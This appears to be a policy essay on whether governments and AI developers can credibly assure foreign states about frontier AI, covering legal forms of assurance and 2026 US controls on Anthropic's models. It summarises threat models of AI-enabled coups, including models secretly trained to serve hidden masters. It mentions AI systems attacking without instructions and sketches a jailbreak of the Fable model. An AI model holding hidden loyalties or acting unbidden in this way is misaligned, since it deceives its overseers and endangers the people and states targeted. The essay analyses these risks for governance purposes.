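In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, such as the leaders of a developer or of a government, seize power over a country. People who try this today need soldiers, officials and technical staff to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Staff can sometimes stop a company's project too. In 2018, as Reis recalls, Google's employees pressured it to back out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. If AI systems did these people's work, leaders would need far fewer people to cooperate.

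One way to do this is to build systems that openly obey a few leaders. Another is to give those leaders exclusive access to the most powerful systems, including help with strategy, hacking and weapons design. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe secret loyalties, in which somebody trains a system to appear to serve its official owner while actually serving someone else. If AI systems help build their successors, they might pass the hidden loyalty on.

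Secret loyalties seriously weaken the comparison between AI and bombers. The home government could buy a model, run it on military computers under military officers, and still not control it if an insider at the developer had trained it to obey somebody else. If insiders then took over the home state, it would still be legally bound by its promise to the forgoing state, but its new rulers would already have shown that they were willing to ignore legal limits.

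This argument is about what future systems could make possible, and there is no example of such a seizure. It depends on AI being able to replace much of the staff of a government or an army. It is not a reason to favour companies over governments or the reverse, because a head of state could carry out the seizure as well as a chief executive could.

### How the risks add up

An invented example shows why the extra parties matter. Suppose that in any year there is a 4% chance that the home government breaks its promise, a 2% chance that a developer causes a breach against the government's will, and a 1% chance that an AI system does so without anybody deciding on it. If the three risks are independent, the promise survives one year with probability 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 93%. To get the figure for ten years, multiply that probability by itself ten times:

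(0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.49

The promise is therefore slightly more likely than not to fail within a decade, although each yearly risk looks small. The table gives the result under other invented assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance that the promise survives ten years |
|---|---|
| The government never breaks its word | 74% |
| The developer and its system never cause a breach | 66% |
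| There are four developers, each with a 2% chance and independent of the others | 27% |
| The developer and its system cause breaches only in years when the government also does | 66% |
| All three yearly chances double after the fifth year | 34% |
| Tighter control cuts the developer's chance to 1% but raises the government's to 5% | 49% |

Even if the government is perfectly honest, the forgoing state faces about a one in four chance of a breach. But the government is still the largest single source of risk in this example, so a state that worried only about companies would be making a mistake.

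The last three rows show the effect of linking the risks, and its direction depends on the kind of link. If the same crises cause all the breaches, the failures overlap and the promise lasts longer on average than it would with independent risks. If a growing lead in AI instead makes the government and the developer bolder and the systems harder to control, all the risks rise together and the figure falls to 34%. In the last row, the government's greater temptation to use what it controls cancels out the gain from restraining the developer.

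### What governments still control

Supporters of the first view can answer that a developer is not an independent power, because its offices, staff and bank accounts are largely in the home country, where police can arrest its executives and courts can order it to stop. The government can also give it direct orders, as it did in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Even Musk claimed to be following sanctions law over Crimea and said he would have obeyed the president.

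Every government acts through agents. Soldiers and spies have their own aims and know things that ministers do not, yet nobody concludes that a state can't promise not to invade its neighbour. The claim that a government cannot promise what a company holds is therefore too strong if taken literally. It is more defensible to say that such a promise deserves less trust until the government controls its AI developers about as well as it controls its army.

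Chesterman accepts that states keep great powers over markets, strategic supplies and companies themselves, and cites American export controls on advanced chips. But he also shows that a government may use these powers inconsistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips. By mid-2026 it had responded to concerns about cybersecurity by providing for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but only on a voluntary basis. A forgoing state that had relied on any one of these policies would have had to revise its judgment within about eighteen months.

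The most useful evidence would be a case in which a developer badly wanted to do something, the government forbade it even though doing so hurt the government's own interests, and the developer stopped in time. An order that the company was happy to follow would be much weaker evidence. It would also help to know how long the armed forces could manage without a particular developer, and whether officials usually learn about dangerous events, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, from their own inspectors or from the companies.

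Records of who ordered the Starshield speed limit would also be useful evidence. If SpaceX imposed it against the government's wishes and was not penalized, that would strongly support the second view. If the White House ordered it, the first view would be right about who controls the capability, though that would do little to reassure Ukraine.

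## The view that developers should give assurances themselves

If nobody can be sure what developers will do with the systems they own, an obvious remedy is to ask developers for promises as well as governments. This is the least developed of the three views, and few writers, if any, set it out in full. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses guarantees as promises that states make, and Patell and Guest mostly do the same. The case for asking developers therefore has to rest largely on international law and on similar promises that technology companies have already made.

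### Why ask the company

An assurance is most valuable when the party giving it can keep it. The home government controls the army, but the developer decides whether to sell hacking services to the forgoing state's enemies or to cut off a system that the state's own hospitals depend on.

If the developer gave its own assurance, the forgoing state would also have a promise from a second party, which could lose its own money by breaking it. States are generally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts, but companies usually aren't. When WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, over attacks on its users, NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. An American appeals court rejected that argument in 2021, and in 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay damages.

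A promise that the forgoing state can enforce adds a second threat to the home government's threat of punishment, *pF*. If *D* is the damages and *q* is the probability that the forgoing state proves the breach and collects them, the two threats together deter the developer when they outweigh its gain, *B*:

*pF* + *qD* > *B*

The extra term matters most when the government depends too heavily on its supplier to punish it, which makes *F* small. But *D* can't exceed what the company owns, and no company could compensate a country for the loss of its independence.

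The benefit of a second promise also depends on what the developer promises. With the invented yearly risks used earlier, the assurance had a 49% chance of surviving ten years. If the developer's promise halves the risk that the developer itself poses, the chance rises to 54%. If the developer also promises to take no part in a breach by its government, and its refusal prevents one such breach in four, the chance rises to 60%. A promise to refuse the government is far more controversial than a promise of good behaviour, but it could help at least as much, even if refusing usually fails to prevent a breach.

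The argument is simpler for positive assurances, because the developer would supply the help itself. Companies can provide such help quickly. The French representative of Amazon's cloud business testified at a parliamentary hearing that it helped Ukraine secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 government bodies in the hours after the 2022 invasion (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

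### When a promise is legally binding

A state can bind itself by making a public statement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the Nuclear Tests cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced that France would stop such tests after its 1974 series. The court held that these statements bound France because people entitled to speak for it had made them publicly and had meant to commit it. No other state had accepted the statements or given anything in return. But the commitment was narrow. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case and failed because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

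The Nuclear Tests rule rests on a state's capacity to take on international obligations by its own word. Companies lack that capacity, so a chief executive can't bind a company in this way. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that his company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If a foreign minister had said the same about a national AI programme, other states could at least have argued that the statement was binding.

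Whether a company's pledge is binding depends on national law, which is usually stricter than the international law on pledges by states. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange. They make an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered for it. A state that had shut down its AI programme because of a developer's pledge would have strong evidence of reliance, but it would still have to show that a statement to the whole world was a promise to it.

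A contract is a better basis. In 1973 and 1974 Libya nationalised the interests of the American oil companies Texaco and California Asiatic. Their concession contracts provided for arbitration and referred to principles of Libyan law that were also principles of international law. Libya refused to take part in the arbitration, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a French jurist, René-Jean Dupuy, as sole arbitrator. He ruled in 1977 that these terms brought the contracts within international law, so the companies could enforce their contractual rights under it, though they did not have the same status as a state. Dupuy ordered Libya to perform the contracts, and Libya later settled by supplying oil worth $152 million.

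In Texaco v. Libya, the companies were enforcing a state's promise, whereas a forgoing state would be enforcing a company's promise. This difference should not matter much, since an arbitration clause binds both sides. The remedy is a bigger worry, because a country under attack needs an order to stop far more than it needs money. When other oil companies brought parallel cases against Libya, the arbitrators awarded damages but would not order performance.

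A company's contract does not bind its government. In 1952 Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that an oil concession Iran had given to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also an agreement between Iran and Britain. The court disagreed, because Britain was not a party to the contract. So if only a developer signs an assurance, its home government is not bound by it.

### Four forms of assurance

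A developer could give its assurance in a public pledge, in a contract with the forgoing state, in an agreement signed alongside its own government, or as a condition of a domestic licence. These forms differ mainly in who could enforce them.

| Form | Who could enforce it | Where | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Customers, investors or regulators, if the company misled them | The home country's courts and agencies | The forgoing state probably has no claim |
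| Contract with arbitration | The forgoing state | An agreed tribunal, then courts wherever the developer has assets | The home government is not a party and may forbid performance |
| Signature beside the government's | The forgoing state, against each promisor separately | Arbitration for the developer, and an agreed court or tribunal for the government | All three parties must agree |
| Licence condition | The home government | Its own regulator and courts | The government can waive it |

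A developer can easily make a public pledge and withdraw it almost as easily. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. A regulator might punish a company for deceiving its customers, but that remedy doesn't extend to others who relied on the pledge.

Under a contract, the forgoing state could begin arbitration without needing permission. Most countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with some exceptions. One exception covers awards that conflict with a country's public policy, and an American judge could easily decide that an order to stop serving the American military does so. The forgoing state would do better to seek to enforce the award against the developer's assets in other countries, or to insist that the developer deposit money in a third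 country before the contract starts.

Companies have accepted arbitration over safety promises before. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, about 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions on factory safety. The unions later took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, and both settled, one for $2.3 million. But the brands signed under heavy public pressure after the collapse, and the sums were small for them.

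If a developer and its government both sign, each can promise something the other can't. Signing a treaty doesn't make a company a party to it, so the developer's promise would probably be a contract attached to the treaty. Pipeline projects already use this arrangement. The 1999 treaty between Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey on the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline, for example, had agreements between each state and the oil companies attached to it. In an AI treaty, the home government could also promise not to order the developer to break its contract. That would remove the most obvious excuse for a breach, although a later government might give the order anyway.

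A licence condition would allow a developer to train, run or export frontier models only if it kept the assurance. Licences can have effects very quickly. In 2026 the United States required one before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. However, the forgoing state could not enforce a licence condition itself. American courts rarely force an agency to act against a company, so if the regulator did nothing, the forgoing state could only complain to the government. A licence condition therefore helps the home government keep its own promise but does not really make the developer a second promisor.

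The joint signature, ideally backed by a licence condition, is therefore the best of the four options for a forgoing state. It is also the hardest to obtain, because it gives a company a say in whether its government can conclude the agreement.

### A specimen clause

A developer's contract with a forgoing state might contain something like this:

A developer could agree with a state not to use the AI systems covered by their agreement to attack, coerce or threaten that state, and not to knowingly help anyone else do so. If the developer learned of such a use, it would have to notify the state within 72 hours and take all reasonable steps to stop it. It could not transfer the weights of a covered system to anyone who had not accepted these duties in writing. Three arbitrators sitting in The Hague would decide any dispute and could order the developer to suspend a covered system.

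The hardest question is whether "any person" in paragraph 1 includes the home government. If it does, the developer may be unable to sell to that government's armed forces without breaking the contract, since it can't supervise what they do with a model on classified computers. If it doesn't, the clause fails to cover what is probably the greatest danger to the forgoing state.

The word "knowingly" leaves another gap. A developer with millions of users will miss some attacks, and the clause gives it a reason not to look closely. Paragraph 1 also doesn't clearly cover an AI system that attacks without instructions, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Paragraph 2 would require the developer to give notice and respond, but only once it knew of the attack, and secrecy laws might forbid it from telling a foreign state anything.

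The parties would also have to define a Covered System so that the definition still applied after several generations of models. They would have to decide whether a steep price rise counts as coercion, and how long the duties last if the developer goes bankrupt or another company buys it. Paragraph 3 covers the sale of the weights but not their theft.

### Three earlier promises by technology companies

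The Cybersecurity Tech Accord of 2018 is the nearest thing to a negative assurance from the technology industry. Its signatories promised to protect all their users from cyberattacks, whatever the attacker's motives, and not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere". The 34 original signatories included Microsoft and Facebook but, as Digital Trends' *Tech companies pledge to not help governments pull off cyberattacks* pointed out, not Apple, Google or Amazon.

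The promise not to help with attacks has no exception for a signatory's own government, which is more than many military suppliers would accept. But it does not define "innocent" or mention attacks on a foreign government or army. The accord has no inspections, penalties or procedures for settling disputes, and the signatories undertook only to report publicly on their progress. *Building a Voice for Peace and Security Online* (2023), their secretariat's five-year review, describes the commitment as a promise not to take part in offensive cyber operations, which is broader than what the companies signed. A forgoing state couldn't rely on either version. The accord mainly shows that dozens of competing companies can agree on such a norm when they give up little by doing so.

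In May 2019, the United States was pressing its allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, out of their new mobile networks. The company's chairman, Liang Hua, said in London that Huawei was willing to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, including Britain's. Huawei would commit to equipment without back doors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in.

Huawei's offer didn't address Britain's main worry, the Chinese state, which would not have been a party to the agreement. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. Huawei's leaders said that they would refuse to spy on customers and that Chinese law did not oblige them to install back doors, but foreign governments doubted that the company could refuse an order from Beijing. In January 2020, Britain decided to allow Huawei a limited role in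 its 5G networks. That July it reversed course, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordering operators to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had made Huawei's supply of chips less reliable, so the reversal did not simply reflect distrust of Huawei's assurances.

American companies now face the same question in Europe. In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. He said Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European governments, store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost in court. These terms are much more specific than the Tech Accord. By offering them, Microsoft also concedes that it might receive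 such an order and have to obey it, a possibility that Huawei's offer did not address.

Six weeks later, a French Senate inquiry tested Microsoft's assurances. Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, conceded under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement, PPC Land reported. His answer concerned access to data, whereas Smith's most striking promise concerned the suspension of services. In both cases, a company can promise to fight an order but can't guarantee that it will win.

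In May 2026 the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, gave evidence to a separate inquiry in the Assemblée nationale, also under oath. She said Microsoft was contractually committed to challenging every demand for customers' data in court, and had never given a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, said Carniaux, a Microsoft employee, had lost his job days after testifying to the Senate. De Bilbao replied that his departure had nothing to do with his testimony.

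Google's answer at the same hearing is more troubling for a forgoing state. When Latombe asked about demands under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an American law on spying, Google's representative said that American law barred the company from discussing them. Google could publish figures only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. A developer in the same position might break its assurance under a secret order and be unable to warn the state it had promised to protect.

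The companies also described arrangements that depend less on promises. Microsoft supplies technology to Bleu, a French cloud service that Orange and Capgemini created, but owns no shares in it and has no operational control. The defence company Thales controls a similar service, S3NS, in which Google has an observer's seat without a vote or a veto. A forgoing state could ask to run a developer's model on its own computers in the same way, so that nobody abroad could switch it off. This would make a positive assurance much stronger, but it would not stop the developer from using its own copy against the forgoing state. The home government might also object to a foreign country holding the weights.

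### Whether companies have any business making such promises

A company might have no right to make a promise, even one it could keep. Chief executives answer to boards and investors, and the public can't vote them out. If they negotiate with foreign states about the use of a technology that might alter the balance of power, they are conducting a kind of foreign policy. They might also choose recipients badly, giving assurances to rich customers but not to countries with little to spend.

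Developers have made a large part of this argument themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, and that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September 2026 that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said at the same meeting that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies.

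OpenAI was writing about rules for the industry, and it objects to companies "acting alone", which a developer that signs beside its government would not be doing. OpenAI's proposal in the same document is also a reason to want the developer's signature. A federal body would test the most capable models and recommend precautions, but would have no power to approve or block their release. Developers would keep that decision, so a government that promised something about those releases would be promising something the developers control.

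The content of the developer's promise also matters. No company is entitled to attack a foreign country, so a promise not to do so takes no decision away from voters. But a company's promise to withhold its systems from its own government's armed forces could let it block a policy that an elected government had chosen. Suppliers may generally choose their customers, which partly answers this objection. A better answer is to ask the government to approve the promise in advance. If it refuses, the forgoing state has learned that the government's negative assurance may not mean much.

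A related problem is that an American law, the Logan Act, makes some private diplomacy a crime. Congress passed the act in 1799 after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to France on his own initiative to negotiate peace. It applies to citizens who deal with a foreign government without authority from the United States, if they intend to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutors seem to have brought charges only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and have never won a conviction.

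An ordinary contract to supply software would clearly not break this law. An executive would take more of a risk by privately persuading a foreign government to give up frontier AI while Washington was in dispute with that government over the same subject. It is unclear whether the word "citizen" covers a corporation, and a court might find the old wording too vague to enforce. But the Act applies only to people acting without authority, so a developer with its government's approval would not break it. The threat of prosecution therefore matters mainly for a developer that wants to give an assurance its own government opposes.

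### A partnership that would bind both

If the government and the developers both have to give assurances, they could do so through a single organisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies. The partners would share the cost of very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Belfield bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, a private contractor builds the aircraft, and allies contribute money in return for work and access.

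Belfield compares the allied partnership with purely private and purely national projects on seven properties. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an adversarial race, second to a national project on security against theft, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate rather than settle it.

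A joint project would appeal to other states mainly because it would make a surprise attack harder to arrange. The leader of a national project could plan one in secret, but the leader of a joint project would have to involve allies and companies, some of which might refuse or reveal the plan. The partners would also have to tell each other when a large training run was due and how much computing power it would use. They could share some of this information with outsiders, along with edited safety assessments, without losing their lead.

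If the pilot project went well, chipmakers might sell their most advanced chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership, and private developers would move their frontier work into it. That would ease the problem of getting a separate promise from every developer. Belfield would exclude rivals such as China from the partnership because of the risk of espionage, but suggests that the partnership could make verifiable commitments to them. A forgoing state could likewise ask the United States, its allies and the companies for a joint assurance.

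But as Belfield describes it, the partnership would not restrain the US government very much. He expects it to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, because it would not accept being outvoted. Allies and companies could complain or withdraw, but the clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies, and a company that left in protest might leave a working copy of the model behind.

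Another of Belfield's proposals could give the other partners more power. His plan for controlling advanced chips describes hardware that would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, so each would have a veto. If the partners could extend this to running finished models, an ally or a developer could block an attack before it began. The US government would have to accept that veto over its own most powerful systems, including during a war.

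## Can the government make a developer comply?

A home government can sign any of these promises, but each depends on developers stopping when the government tells them to. The clearest test of this came in June 2026, when the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models.

### The June 2026 directive

The models were Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that the company had released to the public a few days earlier. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned officials that users could get around those safeguards. Jassy, whose company is a major investor in Anthropic, was reportedly responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*,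 which summarises a Politico report.

Two accounts of the next day differ, but in both the government first tried informal pressure, which failed. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to Axios, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm Washington time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions. The same source said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved its deployment. White House sources told Politico that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a full day and refused, asking to see evidence first, according to Omni's *Källa*, a Swedish summary.

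The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent Anthropic a letter saying it would need a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", which included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The company received the letter at 5:21 pm. The same day, it announced that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, The Next Web (2026) reported.

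Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the grounds for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government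 published no evidence of the danger, so outsiders can't really judge who was right.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that organisations listed in an annex no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he added, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, which allowed Anthropic to begin restoring access worldwide.

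Anthropic's compliance is good evidence that a government can answer for its companies. Anthropic badly wanted to keep selling Fable because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, yet it stopped within hours. The threat of punishment (*pF*) was clearly greater than the gain from disobeying (*B*). Wilful breaches of American export controls carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million each, and anyone with an account could see whether the models were still running.

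The episode is weaker evidence of how the government would treat a developer it needs. Washington did not rely on Fable as the Pentagon relied on Starlink, and it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, so it had less to lose by being strict.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department restricts exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

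Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in every country.

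A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users type questions and get answers, but never receive the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology itself.

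Commerce could reply that access sometimes leaks the technology, because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from finished software, but the rules do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay concludes that the directive's legal backing appears "novel and uncertain".

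Anthropic never challenged the order in court, though one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic obeyed the order on the day it arrived despite its doubtful legality, which suggests that the government's practical power exceeds its clear legal power. A forgoing state could not count on such compliance for decades, because a developer with more at stake might sue and win. Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let Commerce regulate remote access.

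Even if the law behind them were firmer, export controls deal mainly with who receives a technology. They would help a government keep a promise that its developers will not supply the forgoing state's enemies, but they would do much less to stop a developer from using its own computers in California to attack the forgoing state itself.

Other American law partly fills that gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into other people's computers, including many outside the United States, so the home government already forbids some of what a negative assurance would cover. But the act exempts lawfully authorised operations by American intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and a forgoing state would probably worry most about a developer helping those agencies.

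### The power to compel production

The government can use export controls to stop a company from supplying something, or the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require the company to supply it. The act lets the president make a firm accept orders for national defence and fill them before anyone else's, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

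The government could use the act to demand computing time or access to a model, though it is unclear how far it could go. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply or makes only for its own use. A developer would therefore struggle to refuse the military a model it already sells to banks. It would have a better case for refusing to hand over an unreleased model or to train a new one without its usual safeguards.

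Section 707 matters to anyone who signs a contract with a developer because it protects companies from liability for damages or penalties for anything they do, or fail to do, because of an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. American courts have read this protection broadly. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over late deliveries of jets during the Vietnam War, and a jury awarded the airline about $25 million. In 1976 an appeals court overturned the award, holding that informal pressure from officials to put military work first could excuse the delays.

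Suppose a developer had contracted to supply a forgoing state with AI, and the home government then took the necessary computing capacity for its own forces. The developer could break the contract without paying damages in an American court. The deterrent that a contract adds, *qD* in the earlier formula, would shrink to almost nothing when the home government had caused the breach. Arbitrators in The Hague would not have to apply section 707, but they might still excuse the developer because it had no choice. A careful forgoing state would get the home government to agree in advance to pay for any breach it orders.

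The act can also support demands for information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. This reporting duty would have been very useful to a forgoing state, but it lasted about fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

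### Executive Order 14409 and the access lists

Ten days before the directive to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires the head of the National Security Agency to decide, based on classified tests of hacking ability, which systems count as "covered frontier models". It also requires officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government.

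Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This did not protect Anthropic, because Commerce relied on a different law.

The government soon began to influence who received new models. In June it asked OpenAI to limit its next release to users the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed to start with trusted partners, Semafor reported. In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the two developers had drawn up their own lists of early users, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). CNBC's sources expected the choice of partners to pass to Gold Eagle, a new programme in which government and companies work together to find and fix software flaws, according to Quartz (2026).

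A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the official told CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. Even if cooperation is voluntary, any developer has good reason to treat a request as an order after what happened to Anthropic. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls.

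The denial is still awkward for a government that might want to give assurances. In July the White House was telling Americans that the companies make these decisions. To reassure a forgoing state, it would have to say that the companies need its permission for some of them.

A forgoing state cannot read the rules either. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through the finished framework with the leading companies on 4 August and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) added two days later that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records on the framework. On 30 October the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 of them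 in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which the government claimed several exemptions, including the one for classified information.

It is therefore unclear whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises this question in an analysis of what it calls a "de facto" licensing system. Such sharing has happened and been useful, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch. A state that was offered early access in return for giving up frontier AI would need to know whether the framework allowed that access, and at present it would have to rely on the home government's assurance.

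### Control by degrees

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the United States is unlikely to take over its AI companies outright. They expect it to add oversight and control in stages as its security worries grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a more dramatic change. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that some form of government AI project would begin by 2027 or 2028, though he thought the companies might remain private and work rather like defence contractors.

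It is easier for the government, legally and financially, to gain control of AI companies gradually than to seize them. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. If Congress did authorise a seizure of AI companies, the government would have to pay fair compensation under the Constitution. Anthropic's latest valuation alone was above $900 billion, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. Smaller steps are much cheaper. In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad.

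The events of 2026 mostly fit this prediction. Within a few months the government had an early look at new models, a precedent for licensing them, Anthropic's commitment to work with it on releases and a say in who used them first. In September it added the voluntary White House Accord with six technology companies. None of this required the government to own anything. But control could also loosen gradually. In July David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that the country could lose its lead through too much bureaucracy, as the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI caught up with American developers.

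When a government gains control of a developer gradually, through requests and private letters, there is no clear date after which everyone knows who is in charge, as there is with a takeover. The home government can then claim control when it gives a forgoing state the assurance, and deny it when something goes wrong. A clause making the home government answerable for its developers should therefore apply from the day of signature, however much control it has by then.

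The government has also taken these steps for its own purposes, mainly to protect American networks and to keep dangerous tools away from foreigners. It has not yet taken one to protect foreigners from an American developer, so a forgoing state has no example to go on, though the powers might well extend that far.

### China's authority over its developers

China is the other plausible home government, and its legal authority over companies is broader. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public any AI service that could influence opinion. State-backed investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading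 was due to start.

Chinese companies do not always follow officials' wishes, however. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although the internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days, the regulator removed Didi from Chinese app stores, and the following year it fined the company about $1.2 billion. The punishment was severe, but it came after the listing that the regulator had wanted to delay.

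Like the American rules, China's 2023 measures do not cover most internal work, because they exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish the weights of many of their models. The Chinese government could order a company to stop publishing weights, but it could not recall the copies that people abroad had already downloaded.

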